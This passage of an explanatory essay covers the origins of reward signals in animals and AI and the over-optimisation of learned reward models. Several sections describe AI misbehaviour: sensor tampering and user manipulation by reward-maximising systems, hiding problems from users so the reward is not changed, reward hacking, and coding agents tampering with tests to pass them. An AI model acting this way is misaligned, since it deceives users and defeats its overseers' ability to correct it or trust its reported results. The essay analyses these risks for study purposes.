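The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that most agents would be very surprised to find themselves shut in a dark room, because their prior beliefs exclude it. These beliefs may be learned or innate, such as an aversion to dehydration that natural selection has produced. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

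The formula for risk supports this reply. If an agent's preferences are 0.99 for light and 0.01 for darkness, staying in the dark has a risk of 4.6 and staying in the light has a risk of 0.01. But the reply works only because someone, or evolution, has already given the agent a preference for light. If the two numbers were swapped, the same agent would look for a dark room and stay there.

Another reply relies on curiosity rather than a preference for light. If an agent prefers light and darkness equally, a room that is always dark has a risk of 0.69, while one where the light is unpredictably on half the time has a risk of 0, so the agent would choose the changing room. This reply is weaker over the long run. Sajid and colleagues expect an agent without preferences to lose its sense of purpose in an unchanging environment once it has little left to learn there.

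The objection is strongest against agents that learn their preferences from their own observations. If such an agent spends its first days in the dark, it will come to prefer darkness, and being in the dark will no longer surprise it. The agent that learned to go straight to the hole in the ice had, in effect, the same problem.

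## Taking value from bodily needs, evolution and curiosity

Animals act as if they had a loss function, although no programmer wrote one for them. A thirsty rat looks for water, and a person who misses a cup by ten centimetres takes more care with the next attempt than one who missed by a millimetre. If nervous systems can produce values without a designer, a program might be able to as well.

### Measuring the loss behind a movement

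In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert measured the loss people use when they point at a target. Researchers who modelled movement had usually assumed squared error because it keeps the calculations simple. Körding and Wolpert added errors from a lopsided distribution to people's movements and recorded where people aimed in response. The mode, median and mean of such a distribution differ, so where people aim shows which loss they are minimising.

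This is the salt problem in reverse. If we know the engineer's beliefs and see her order 13.5 tonnes, we can infer that she minimises squared error. If she orders about 11.1 tonnes instead, her choice is consistent with a loss equal to the error raised to the power 1.67.

Körding and Wolpert found that the cost of an error followed a power law and rose more slowly than squared error, especially for large misses, according to *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015). A curve that flattens out completely for large errors also fitted their data well. To tell the two apart, Sensinger and colleagues asked 24 people to follow a moving line with a cursor that they controlled through electrodes on their forearm muscles. Typical errors with this clumsy control were about a centimetre, compared with 0.025 centimetres in the earlier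 experiment. The best exponent was 1.69, almost the same as Körding and Wolpert's, so doubling an error made it about 3.2 times as bad. The flattening curve fitted only if they widened it from about 2 centimetres to 17, which suggests that the power law is the better general description.

However, people's movements don't always follow the goal they have been given. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) told people to hit a target and secretly shifted the cursor sideways by amounts from a lopsided distribution. Some of them also got two cents and a pleasant sound for each hit. They would have hit the target most often by correcting for the most common shift, but they corrected for the average shift, which minimises squared error. They corrected for the most common shift only when the feedback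 showed whether they had hit but not how far they had missed.

The participants' nervous systems probably corrected visible errors automatically, but an observer who inferred values from these movements might conclude that the participants cared more about squared error than about money. A measured loss function may therefore describe one mechanism in the brain rather than what the person wants overall. It also covers only errors of aim, so it doesn't show why anyone would reach for the cup.

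### Dopamine and the source of reward

Dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, seems a more promising place to look for the origin of values. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the main theory to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. It compared recordings from monkeys with the correction term in temporal-difference learning, the method that the program in the two-room building used:

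δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ (delta) is the reward prediction error. Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets juice with a reward of 1. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, V is 0 everywhere, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned that the light predicts juice, the light has a value of 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while the unexpected light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice doesn't arrive after the light, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

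In those experiments, between 55% and 80% of the dopamine cells fired more at unexpected juice or at a cue that predicted it, didn't change their firing when fully expected juice arrived, and fired less when expected juice didn't come. Later experiments tested whether this signal causes learning. An animal that already expects food after a sound normally learns nothing about a light that comes on with the sound, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine cells as the food arrived, the rats did learn about the light.

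The theory has exceptions. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine cells that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't carry this signal at all. Dopamine can also rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple version of the theory doesn't predict.

Even if the theory is right, it explains how animals learn from rewards, but not what makes something rewarding. In the equation, r is an input. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced that input with an artificial one. They gave mice an odour to smell and then, on three quarters of trials, stimulated dopamine fibres directly instead of providing food or drink. Over time, the odour alone began to trigger dopamine, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation didn't come. Both effects were small, about 5% of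 the response to unexpected water, but the circuit had learned to predict an event that didn't benefit the mice. In ordinary life, something else must determine why water triggers dopamine and sand doesn't.

The same experiments suggest that wiring may also set the discount factor, γ. When Campbell and colleagues stimulated cells that feed into the dopamine system in untrained mice, the response matched the formula with a γ of about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward five seconds away has 4% of the weight of an immediate one. An earlier estimate that they cite was about 0.9 per second, which would give it 59%, so the value is still very uncertain. If wiring does set γ, evolution has set a part of the goal which, as Bowling and colleagues showed, a designer would otherwise have to choose.

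### Reward as a return to balance

Most theories of reinforcement learning don't treat the bodily origins of reward, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer an account of them. Animals keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Each variable has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

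D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the present level of variable i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m determine how quickly the drive grows. The reward for an outcome that changes the body's state by K is the fall in drive:

**r = D(H) − D(H + K)**

Let n be 4 and m be 2. If only one variable is away from its set point, the drive is the square of its distance from that point. The table shows the rewards for several meals.

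| State before the meal | Size of meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units short of food | 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 1 unit short of food | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 unit short of food | 4 | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| 4 units short of food and 4 short of water | 2 | 22.6 − 16.5 = 6.1 |

The same meal is worth 12 to a hungry animal and nothing to one that is nearly full, because it takes the nearly full animal as far above the set point as it was below. Thirst roughly halves the value of food, which agrees with experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another. The formula also makes a hungry animal cautious. If it is 4 units short, a sure meal of 2 is worth 12, while an even chance of a meal of 4 or nothing is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8.

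Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. We can see why by adding up the rewards over equal steps. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, then

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing its later drives. Suppose it is 4 units short and can eat a 4-unit meal either now or after waiting two steps. With γ = 0.9, eating now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 0.81 × 16 = 12.96. With γ = 1, any reward lost when the drive rises is regained when it later falls, so both choices are worth 16. An animal that didn't discount future rewards would have no reason to eat today instead of next month, even if it nearly starved in between. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the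 future.

The theory explains why animals sometimes counter a change in their bodies before it happens. In one experiment, animals got a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals became too warm because they had learned to heat themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing.

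Animals must also judge a meal before they have digested it. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same water straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin therefore calculate reward from an estimate of K based on taste and other sensations. Taste is a proxy for nourishment, so the estimate can be wrong, and food manufacturers can exploit this. For example, saccharin tastes as if it contains sugar, so an animal may work for it although it meets no need. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for especially tasty food. With T = 3, the next one-unit bite has a reward of 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 even when the animal is exactly at its set point, so it keeps eating.

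This theory derives rewards from a loss function, the drive, which assigns a loss to every state of the body. The drive's set points and exponents must also come from somewhere, and Keramati and Gutkin treat them as free parameters of evolution. They also equate the drive with surprise, so that states near the set point are probable. This makes the set point a kind of preferred observation, as in active inference.

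An engineer could give a household robot set points for battery charge and motor temperature, and the robot could learn when to visit the charger. But it would have no reason to pick up a sock unless someone added a set point for the number of socks on the floor.

### Letting evolution or a search find the reward

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved the values of simulated creatures that had to find plants and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One scored how good the creature's current situation was, and didn't change during the creature's life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from experience, with a rise in the score acting as a reward. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited slightly altered networks.

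Although no one programmed the creatures to value plants, those whose scoring network happened to favour plants learned to approach them, ate more and had more offspring. Populations that combined learning with evolution generally survived longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone.

Ackley and Littman wrote the rules of the world, including how much energy a plant contained and what a predator did, and those rules determined which values survived without a formula for fitness. They also found that evolution can stop keeping values accurate. If creatures inherit good enough habits, a poor scoring network does them little harm, so natural selection no longer removes it.

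A designer who wants something other than survival has to replace natural selection with an explicit test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, set out the resulting problem, which they credit to Lewis and colleagues in 2010:

R* = arg max F(π_R)

Here π_R is the policy that a program learns by training on reward R, and F is a fitness function that scores policies. "Arg max" means the R whose policy scores highest. Like the task score in RF-Agent, F measures the results of a reward, but the program doesn't train on F itself.

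Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that the reward that makes an agent fittest can differ from the fitness measure itself. In one simulation, an agent lives on a grid with food in one place and water in another, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so thirst affects fitness only indirectly. But the best reward they found made being both hungry and thirsty worse than being hungry alone. An agent with that reward learns sooner to drink, so it eats more over its life.

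In another of their simulations, the agent can open boxes, but food appears in them only during the second half of its life. The best reward encouraged opening boxes from the start, so the agent already knew how to get the food when it appeared. A biologist who studied only the first half of the agent's life might conclude that it enjoyed opening boxes for its own sake.

The agents benefited from these extra rewards because they were slow learners with limited foresight. An agent that could plan perfectly over its whole life would do best with fitness itself as its reward. A good evolved reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on how fitness is defined. If an engineer copied that reward into a more capable program, the program might open boxes when eating would raise its fitness more.

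Trying every possible reward takes too long, so researchers often use meta-learning, in which an outer learning process improves an inner one. Suppose a program has one setting, x, which starts at 0, and the outer process controls a weight, w, in the program's reward. After some training, x becomes 0.5w. If the fitness score is −(x − 1)², it is now −(0.5w − 1)², and its slope with respect to w is 1 − 0.5w. The slope is 1 at w = 0, so the outer process raises w until it reaches 2, where x is 1 and the score is highest. Real systems do this with millions of settings, and estimate the slope by tracing the effect of a change in the reward through the program's training.

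*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied this approach to a larger part of the learner. An outer process discovered the rule by which agents learn, and that rule did better on Atari games than rules people had designed. It included predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. But only the learning rule was new, and the outer process judged it by the points the games awarded.

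Liu and colleagues search for the reward itself, but with a language model rather than meta-learning in this strict sense. The model writes small reward modules, each for one aspect of a robot's task, and the program takes their weighted sum. Each weight depends partly on the model's assessment of the module and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with the robot's task performance during training. The program keeps successful modules for later rounds and returns to the previous set if a round goes badly.

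Liu and colleagues report that, on 17 simulated tasks, this approach beat earlier language-model methods by 25.2% for movement and 6.6% for handling objects. The earlier methods included Eureka and RF-Agent, which rewrite whole reward functions. Some of the weights thus come from data instead of guesswork, but a correlation can mislead. If a robot that runs better also swings its arms more, the program may give weight to arm-swinging. The task score F, which Liu and colleagues take as given, should expose this when the next round of training goes badly, provided F measures what the designer wants.

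### Rewarding an agent for what it learns

Animals also learn things that bring them no immediate reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work by Edward Tolman and others in which animals explored without reinforcement and later used what they had learned to guide their behaviour. A program can do something similar if its reward is information.

The physicist's word "surprise" from active inference gives the simplest formula. Laurent Orseau, who has studied what he calls knowledge-seeking agents, gave a version of AIXI the utility function

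u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

where h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and ξ(h) (xi) is the probability that its beliefs assigned to those observations, given its actions. Wyeth and Hutter mention these agents as an example of the utility functions that their extension of AIXI allows, and describe them as exploring out of "an intrinsic desire for surprise".

Suppose an agent that seeks surprise has two machines. The first has a lever that always turns on a light of the same colour, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be red or green. The second tosses a fair coin. The first pull of the lever gives 1 bit of surprise, because the colour that appears had a probability of 1/2, and later pulls give 0. Every coin toss gives 1 bit. The agent will therefore pull the lever at most a few times and then watch coin tosses for the rest of its life, although it learns nothing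 from them.

Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in 2013 by rewarding the change in the agent's beliefs instead:

**r = KL[beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it]**

After the first pull, the agent's probability for the right colour goes from 1/2 to 1, so the information gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The coin toss doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how the machines work, so the reward for it is 0. In active inference, this information gain equals the entropy of observations minus ambiguity.

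Practical programs usually reward an agent's prediction errors, which are easier to compute. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments using only this reward. In the video game Super Mario Bros., an agent found its way through 11 levels. It wasn't directly rewarded for surviving, but dying sent it back to the start, where it earned little reward because it could already predict what would happen.

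This success is partly due to game designers, who tend to put new scenery beyond each obstacle, so an agent that looks for novelty also makes progress. Burda and colleagues tested a case where novelty didn't bring progress by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly because the television, like the coin, produced endless prediction errors.

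An answer was valuable to the machine that could ask about its utility function only if the answer might change a choice. A curious agent, by contrast, will pull the lever even if the colour of the light could never matter to it.

Building such an agent can still be sensible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer a prize of 1 for naming the colour. If the offer is made, an agent that has to guess can expect 0.5, while one that has pulled the lever will get 1. The pull is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, provided the agent can't pull the lever later. The designer may not be able to list such opportunities in advance, but a general reward for information covers many of them. Evolution may have made animals curious for the same reason.

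But information gain doesn't rank outcomes by how good they are for anyone. A knowledge-seeking household robot would have a reason to drop a plate just to see what happens. If the robot has a fixed list of hypotheses, its initial uncertainty limits the total information it can expect to gain. In the lever example, the limit is 1 bit. Once the robot has learned everything it can, every action is worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer tidying the house to damaging it.

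### Grounding rewards in measured consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed another source of value in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to training programs on judgements people make before anyone has seen an answer's effects. A rater can say whether a cake recipe looks good, but people who eat the cake know more. Silver and Sutton want programs to act in the world over long periods and learn from "grounded" rewards, meaning rewards based on measured consequences. These might be heart rate, sleep and steps walked for a health assistant, or exam results for a language tutor.

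A program that measures people's health has an advantage over a reward model. If raters wrongly believe that a certain diet works, a model trained on their judgements will recommend it, while the program can discover that they are wrong. The program could also find a good plan that no rater would have thought of.

The world contains a huge number of measurements, however, and none is labelled as good. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could turn the available measurements into a reward. The system would then adjust the network according to how satisfied the user said they were. The program would maximise the measurements in the short term, while the user's feedback would determine over time which measurements counted.

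Suppose a health assistant's reward is w × (thousands of steps) + (1 − w) × (hours of sleep). One plan gives the user 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, and another gives 8,000 steps and 8 hours. The first scores higher by 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, so the assistant recommends it if w is above one third. If the user complains of exhaustion, the assistant can lower w below one third and recommend the second plan instead. The sensors measure steps and sleep, but the assistant learns how to weigh them from the complaint. The company that built the assistant also chose its sensors and decided how much a complaint should count.

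Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 forum post that the proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem, meaning that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its designers intended. A capable program that maximises sensor readings has an incentive to interfere with the sensors, and one that maximises user satisfaction has an incentive to manipulate the user. Byrnes accepts that human brains have built-in rewards that lead many people to care about others, but says nobody knows how to write those rewards down.

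Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They discuss the standard example of a program that makes as many paperclips as possible, and suggest that its reward could be changed in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They also argue that experiments in the physical world take time, which would slow the program down and give people more opportunity to react.

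Their reply works if the program can't influence the signs of concern. If it can, it is like the child who chose which parent to ask about a career. It might keep its users from noticing a problem, since a user who notices may change the reward to one that is harder to earn. Users can correct a health assistant that makes them tired, because they feel tired whatever it tells them, but they would find it harder to correct one whose harmful effects appear only years later or fall on somebody else.

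## Optimising a learned value signal without being misled by its errors

A learned value signal can mislead an agent even if the agent never interferes with its sensors or manipulates its users. Every learned score contains errors, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one whose score is too high.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a program drafts 1,000 answers to a question and a reward model scores them. The true values of the answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

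The winner's true value is only about 2.3, whereas a perfect judge would have found an answer worth 3.24. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of a given score. More generally, if the errors have variance v, an answer with score S has an expected true value of S/(1 + v).

Picking the highest score is still worthwhile here, because a random answer is worth 0 on average. With errors of this kind, adding more candidates always helps, although the improvement is smaller than the score indicates.

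Rare, very large errors can remove nearly all of the gain. Suppose that for one answer in a hundred, the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. About ten of the 1,000 answers will be affected, and the one with the largest positive error will almost always have the highest score. That score will average about 150, nearly all of it error.

| Answers to choose from | True value of the winner, ordinary errors | True value of the winner, one wild error per hundred |
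|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 1.53 | **1.26** |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | **2.29** | 0.03 |

When the learned value signal has wild errors, the program does best by choosing among about 40 answers. If it chooses among 1,000, it does hardly better than picking at random.

The usual accuracy test would barely distinguish these two reward models. On random pairs of answers, the one with ordinary errors ranks the better answer higher 75% of the time, and the one with wild errors does so 74.5% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations already separate accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of a policy trained on the reward model. In this example, reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce policies that perform very differently.

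### Experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

Measuring this effect with people would mean paying for ratings of a huge number of answers, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

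As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias describe in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Beyond a certain K, the score stalled or fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

For a program that picks the best of N answers, the usual formula is

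K = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. In the example with ordinary errors, the winner's true value is 0.92 times √K in the first case and 0.94 times √K in the second. Ordinary errors are therefore enough to produce the rise that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. The fall needs something else, such as wild errors.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxies led to higher gold scores in its experiments, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested. Other studies disagree about whether more capable systems over-optimise more. In one, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In another, which trained models directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Aouad and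 colleagues mention that the same rise and fall appears with such methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment to test how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they had every proxy pick the best of N answers, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across all values of N.

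The peak gain closely followed the formula

a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Additional data therefore brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and the formula implies that the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. However, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation for this proxy, and on that formula 150 million would be enough. The results rule out steady growth much more clearly than they distinguish between these two curves.

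Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the pattern. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the true values of answers are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so a program can do no better than to find the best one it has data on. The best of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). Together with the limit on K, this gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

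where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond the point where K is about log(pM), further optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can therefore raise K by log 10 = 2.3. The formula doesn't tell the developer where to start, because p is an idealisation that stands for how well data about one prompt carries over to another.

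The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. But no people rated these answers, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They also used the gold score to find each peak. A developer who wants to satisfy real people has no gold score, so they would have to find the peak by collecting new human judgements during optimisation.

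### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Developers can limit over-optimisation by subtracting from the learned score a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If the penalty is K/β, where K is the KL divergence of the new policy from the original, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

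Suppose the original policy gives an odd answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer 6 and every other answer 1. The optimised policy gives the odd answer 1.2% of the time at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2. The penalty works well here if it is strong enough (a low β), but it would suppress a brilliant answer that was equally rare just as much. It also fails when the error is very large. If the odd answer scored 100, the policy would give it almost every time even at β = 0.5.

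An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. In the example with 1,000 answers and ordinary errors, averaging four models with independent errors raises the true value of the top-scoring answer from 2.29 to 2.90. If the models share half of their error variance, perhaps because they learned from the same raters, averaging raises it only to 2.54.

Averaging offers little protection against wild errors, because if one of four models overrates an answer by 100, that error still adds 25 to the average. Using the lowest score from any model is safer, since an answer can then win by a wild error only if every model makes one. If two models each make wild errors on one answer in 100, and their errors are independent, both will do so on only one answer in 10,000. This pessimistic rule also penalises good answers that one model underrates. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles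 and pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation. One of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), concluded that ensembles mitigate the problem without eliminating it.

Neither method adds new information about what people want. Developers can get such information by asking people to rate the answers that the current policy produces, then retraining the reward model on those ratings. The ratings are particularly useful because they cover the answers that the old reward model scored highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

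### A theorem about objectives fixed in advance

A proxy will nearly always leave some room for this problem. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a proof that if an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy can be unhackable only in trivial cases. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, and neither is constant, some shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The proof doesn't show how harmful that shift would be, or whether training would lead to it.

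Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when optimising a proxy reward would lead to catastrophe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes instead of actions. In their model, the designer has a true reward function, r\*, but gives the agent a fixed proxy, r̂. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

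They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained controller, so it falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The other is extremely capable and maximises a randomly chosen reward function, so it may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between the expected true rewards of the two robots.

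The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about r\* that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

**I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL[V† ‖ ε]**

Here I is the information in bits. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. The number ε is the expected true reward from maximising a random objective, plus half its standard deviation. The divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε.

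Suppose V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, so the divergence is 2.33 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward. A choice between two answers provides at most 1 bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. There might be a million situations, each with its own set of attainable outcomes. The agent will be in only one of them, but the designer doesn't know which, so the proxy needs information about good outcomes in all of them.

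Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is prohibitive in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate is very rough. The theorem depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, and if one outcome in a thousand were safe, that would be only about 10 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, which they might be if most possible outcomes are as disordered as random pixels on a screen.

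How far do the assumptions hold? No existing agent knows its environment perfectly or maximises its objective completely. More capable agents come closer to this, but the theorem doesn't show how close an agent can get before the danger begins. Developers also revise objectives when they see bad results. Marklund and colleagues accept that continuing feedback could reduce the burden on the designer, and leave open when it would be enough. (An agent might try to influence that feedback, like the child choosing which parent to ask.)

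The least realistic assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who minds a broken plate will probably mind a broken cup. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group, so p is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p will remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same situations.

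This is the weakest step in the argument. A broad group, such as all the outcomes in which a family finds its house as it left it, might be attainable in almost any situation. If p were 0.5, the formula would require only 4.7 bits. However, the broader a group is, the less likely people are to value everything in it equally. The theorem is a good reason not to give an extremely capable agent a permanent objective based on a modest amount of data, but it doesn't establish that every learned objective leads to catastrophe.

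Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, a mild condition guarantees that some proxy, optimised by some limited amount, beats the harmless baseline. In the table above, the program likewise did best with a limited amount, about 40 answers. The law doesn't provide a way to find the right amount or to check whether a particular proxy is suitable.

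### A learned signal that beat checked outcomes

A learned signal can also be more useful than the outcome check it learned from. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, while also training the reward model that judged it. After each attempt, a script written by people checks whether the task succeeded, giving an outcome O of 1 or −1. The reward model judges each step three times, giving 1 for progress and −1 for a mistake. The reward for the step is

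R = O + (average of the three judgements)

Suppose two of the three judgements of a step are positive, so their average is 1/3. R is then 1.33 if the attempt succeeded and −0.67 if it failed. The reward model receives R times its own judgement, so its reward for a positive judgement is 1.33 after a success and −0.67 after a failure. Over many attempts, it learns from the outcomes which steps tend to lead to success.

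The full system also adjusts task difficulty to suit the agent. It raised the success rate from 40.4% to 52.1% on the kinds of computer tasks used in training, and from 16.1% to 21.3% on other kinds. The benefit of training the reward model, instead of keeping it fixed, is not clearly supported. Training it raised success on the familiar kinds from 48.3% to 49.6%, a difference of about three of the 230 test tasks.

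Wang and colleagues then trained an agent using only the improved reward model's step judgements. It did better than an agent trained only on the results of outcome scripts, probably because a training attempt could last 30 steps and the script gave one result for the whole attempt, while the reward model could identify which steps helped.

This is evidence in favour of learned signals, but the reward model had learned from the scripts, so people had already defined success for it. The experiment shows that a learned signal can apply that definition across the steps of a task more usefully than the original check does, but it doesn't show that the definition was unnecessary.

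### Scoring robots from video

A robot's reward model usually has to judge success from camera images. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate check.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, review 114 methods of scoring robots and test 27 scoring systems on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The videos include robots that go through the motions without effect, put an object in the wrong place, or succeed and then undo their work.

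The best systems were fairly good at comparing finished attempts. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one for its task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. But with three other systems, at least half of the failed attempts in two of the test groups scored as well as a typical success.

The systems were much worse at following progress during an attempt. About nine in ten changes in the videos were improvements, so the hard part was noticing setbacks. The table shows results for three of the systems.

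| System | Share of setbacks it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the video's frames in order | 24% | 74% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward nevertheless does well on a common measure of quality, the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful attempts. Its correlation is 0.81, but a score that ignored the video and simply measured elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Liang and colleagues also found that none of the systems could report when the camera didn't show what they needed, and that larger versions of a model did about as well as smaller ones.

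A developer can therefore use the best of these systems to choose between finished attempts or to filter training data. Training a robot on their step-by-step scores is riskier, because this rewards high-scoring behaviour whether or not it completes the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised. They cite *CriticHack*, a 2026 study in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both the robot's success rate and how often it failed by handling the wrong object. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures.

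### Written tests have the same weakness

A handwritten test is also a proxy. It covers the cases its author thought of, and an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the work. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that improved their benchmark results by tampering with the tests.

Such tampering also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests for 70 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it tampered with the tests for 30 of those 70. Its success rate is 70% if every pass counts, and 40% if tampering counts as failure.

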